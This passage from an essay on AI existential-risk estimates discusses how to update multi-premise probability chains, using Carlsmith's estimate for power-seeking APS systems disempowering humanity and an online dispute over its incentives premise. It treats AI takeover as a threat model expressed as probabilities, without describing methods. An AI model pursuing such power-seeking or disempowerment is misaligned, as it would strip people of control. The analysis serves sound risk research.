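A new entry doesn't necessarily justify a higher total. Suppose someone puts the overall risk at 10%, including 2% for dangers she hasn't thought of. She then reads about a new one and gives it a 1% chance. If this is the kind of danger she was allowing for, she should cut the 2% to 1% and leave the total at 10%. Readers who made no allowance for unknown dangers will need to raise their totals, and they should also allow for further discoveries.

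Authors could say what evidence would persuade them to remove an entry. They could also describe how strong the current evidence is, as Bengio and colleagues do, so that readers can compare editions and notice when a danger has lessened.

### Premises that age

A chain can become harder to update because readers no longer understand its words the same way. In a 2025 online discussion, a critic dismissed Carlsmith's 5% estimate because it included "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI". By then, companies were already trying to build AI agents, so the figure sounded absurd.

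Another participant pointed out that this wasn't what Carlsmith had written. His 80% was the chance of strong incentives to build APS systems, and not every AI agent is an APS system. The critic accepted the correction. The participant who made it still thought Carlsmith's argument suffered from the multiple-stage fallacy, partly because AI could take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems.

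The participant who had corrected the critic then suggested that the right number was 90%, or perhaps 95%, depending on the exact definition. The remaining doubt was that some other kind of AI might be more useful by the time APS systems became feasible. Someone else couldn't imagine a definition of strong incentives that the world didn't already meet, and offered to bet on it with a threshold of $1 billion in annual spending, but the first participant had meant something much larger. A reader also complained that Carlsmith hadn't explained what would count as "strong".

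The dispute changes the total only modestly. If timelines are certain and the later premises keep their original values, the total is 7.9% with incentives at 80%, 8.9% at 90% and 9.9% at 100%. But the dispute shows that people can't easily tell when events have settled a premise. Carlsmith acknowledged that his claims were imprecise. He was more precise about high-impact failures, specifying a trillion dollars of damage in 2021 dollars so that inflation wouldn't gradually make the premise easier to satisfy.

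A spending threshold would make the incentives premise easier to check, but it could be a poor measure of the incentive to build APS systems. Companies might spend billions on AI agents that don't qualify as APS systems, or build APS systems cheaply. An author who rewrites a premise to fix such problems should also reconsider the probabilities of later premises, since they are conditional on the old version.

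Carlsmith's own update is hard to follow for a different reason, since he gave only a new total of more than 10%. If he still meant the product of the same six premises, at least one of the last four must have become more likely, because raising timelines and incentives to 100% in his original figures would have brought the total to only 9.9%. If he had raised timelines to 85% and incentives to 90%, for example, the total would have been 7.6%, and the combined probability of the last four premises would have had to rise by about a third to bring it to 10%.

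The increase might have come from alignment difficulty, high-impact failures or disempowerment. Disempowerment is a plausible candidate, because Carlsmith had told Soares he was thinking of revising it. To judge whether later alignment research should bring the total back down, a reader would need the new figure for each premise.
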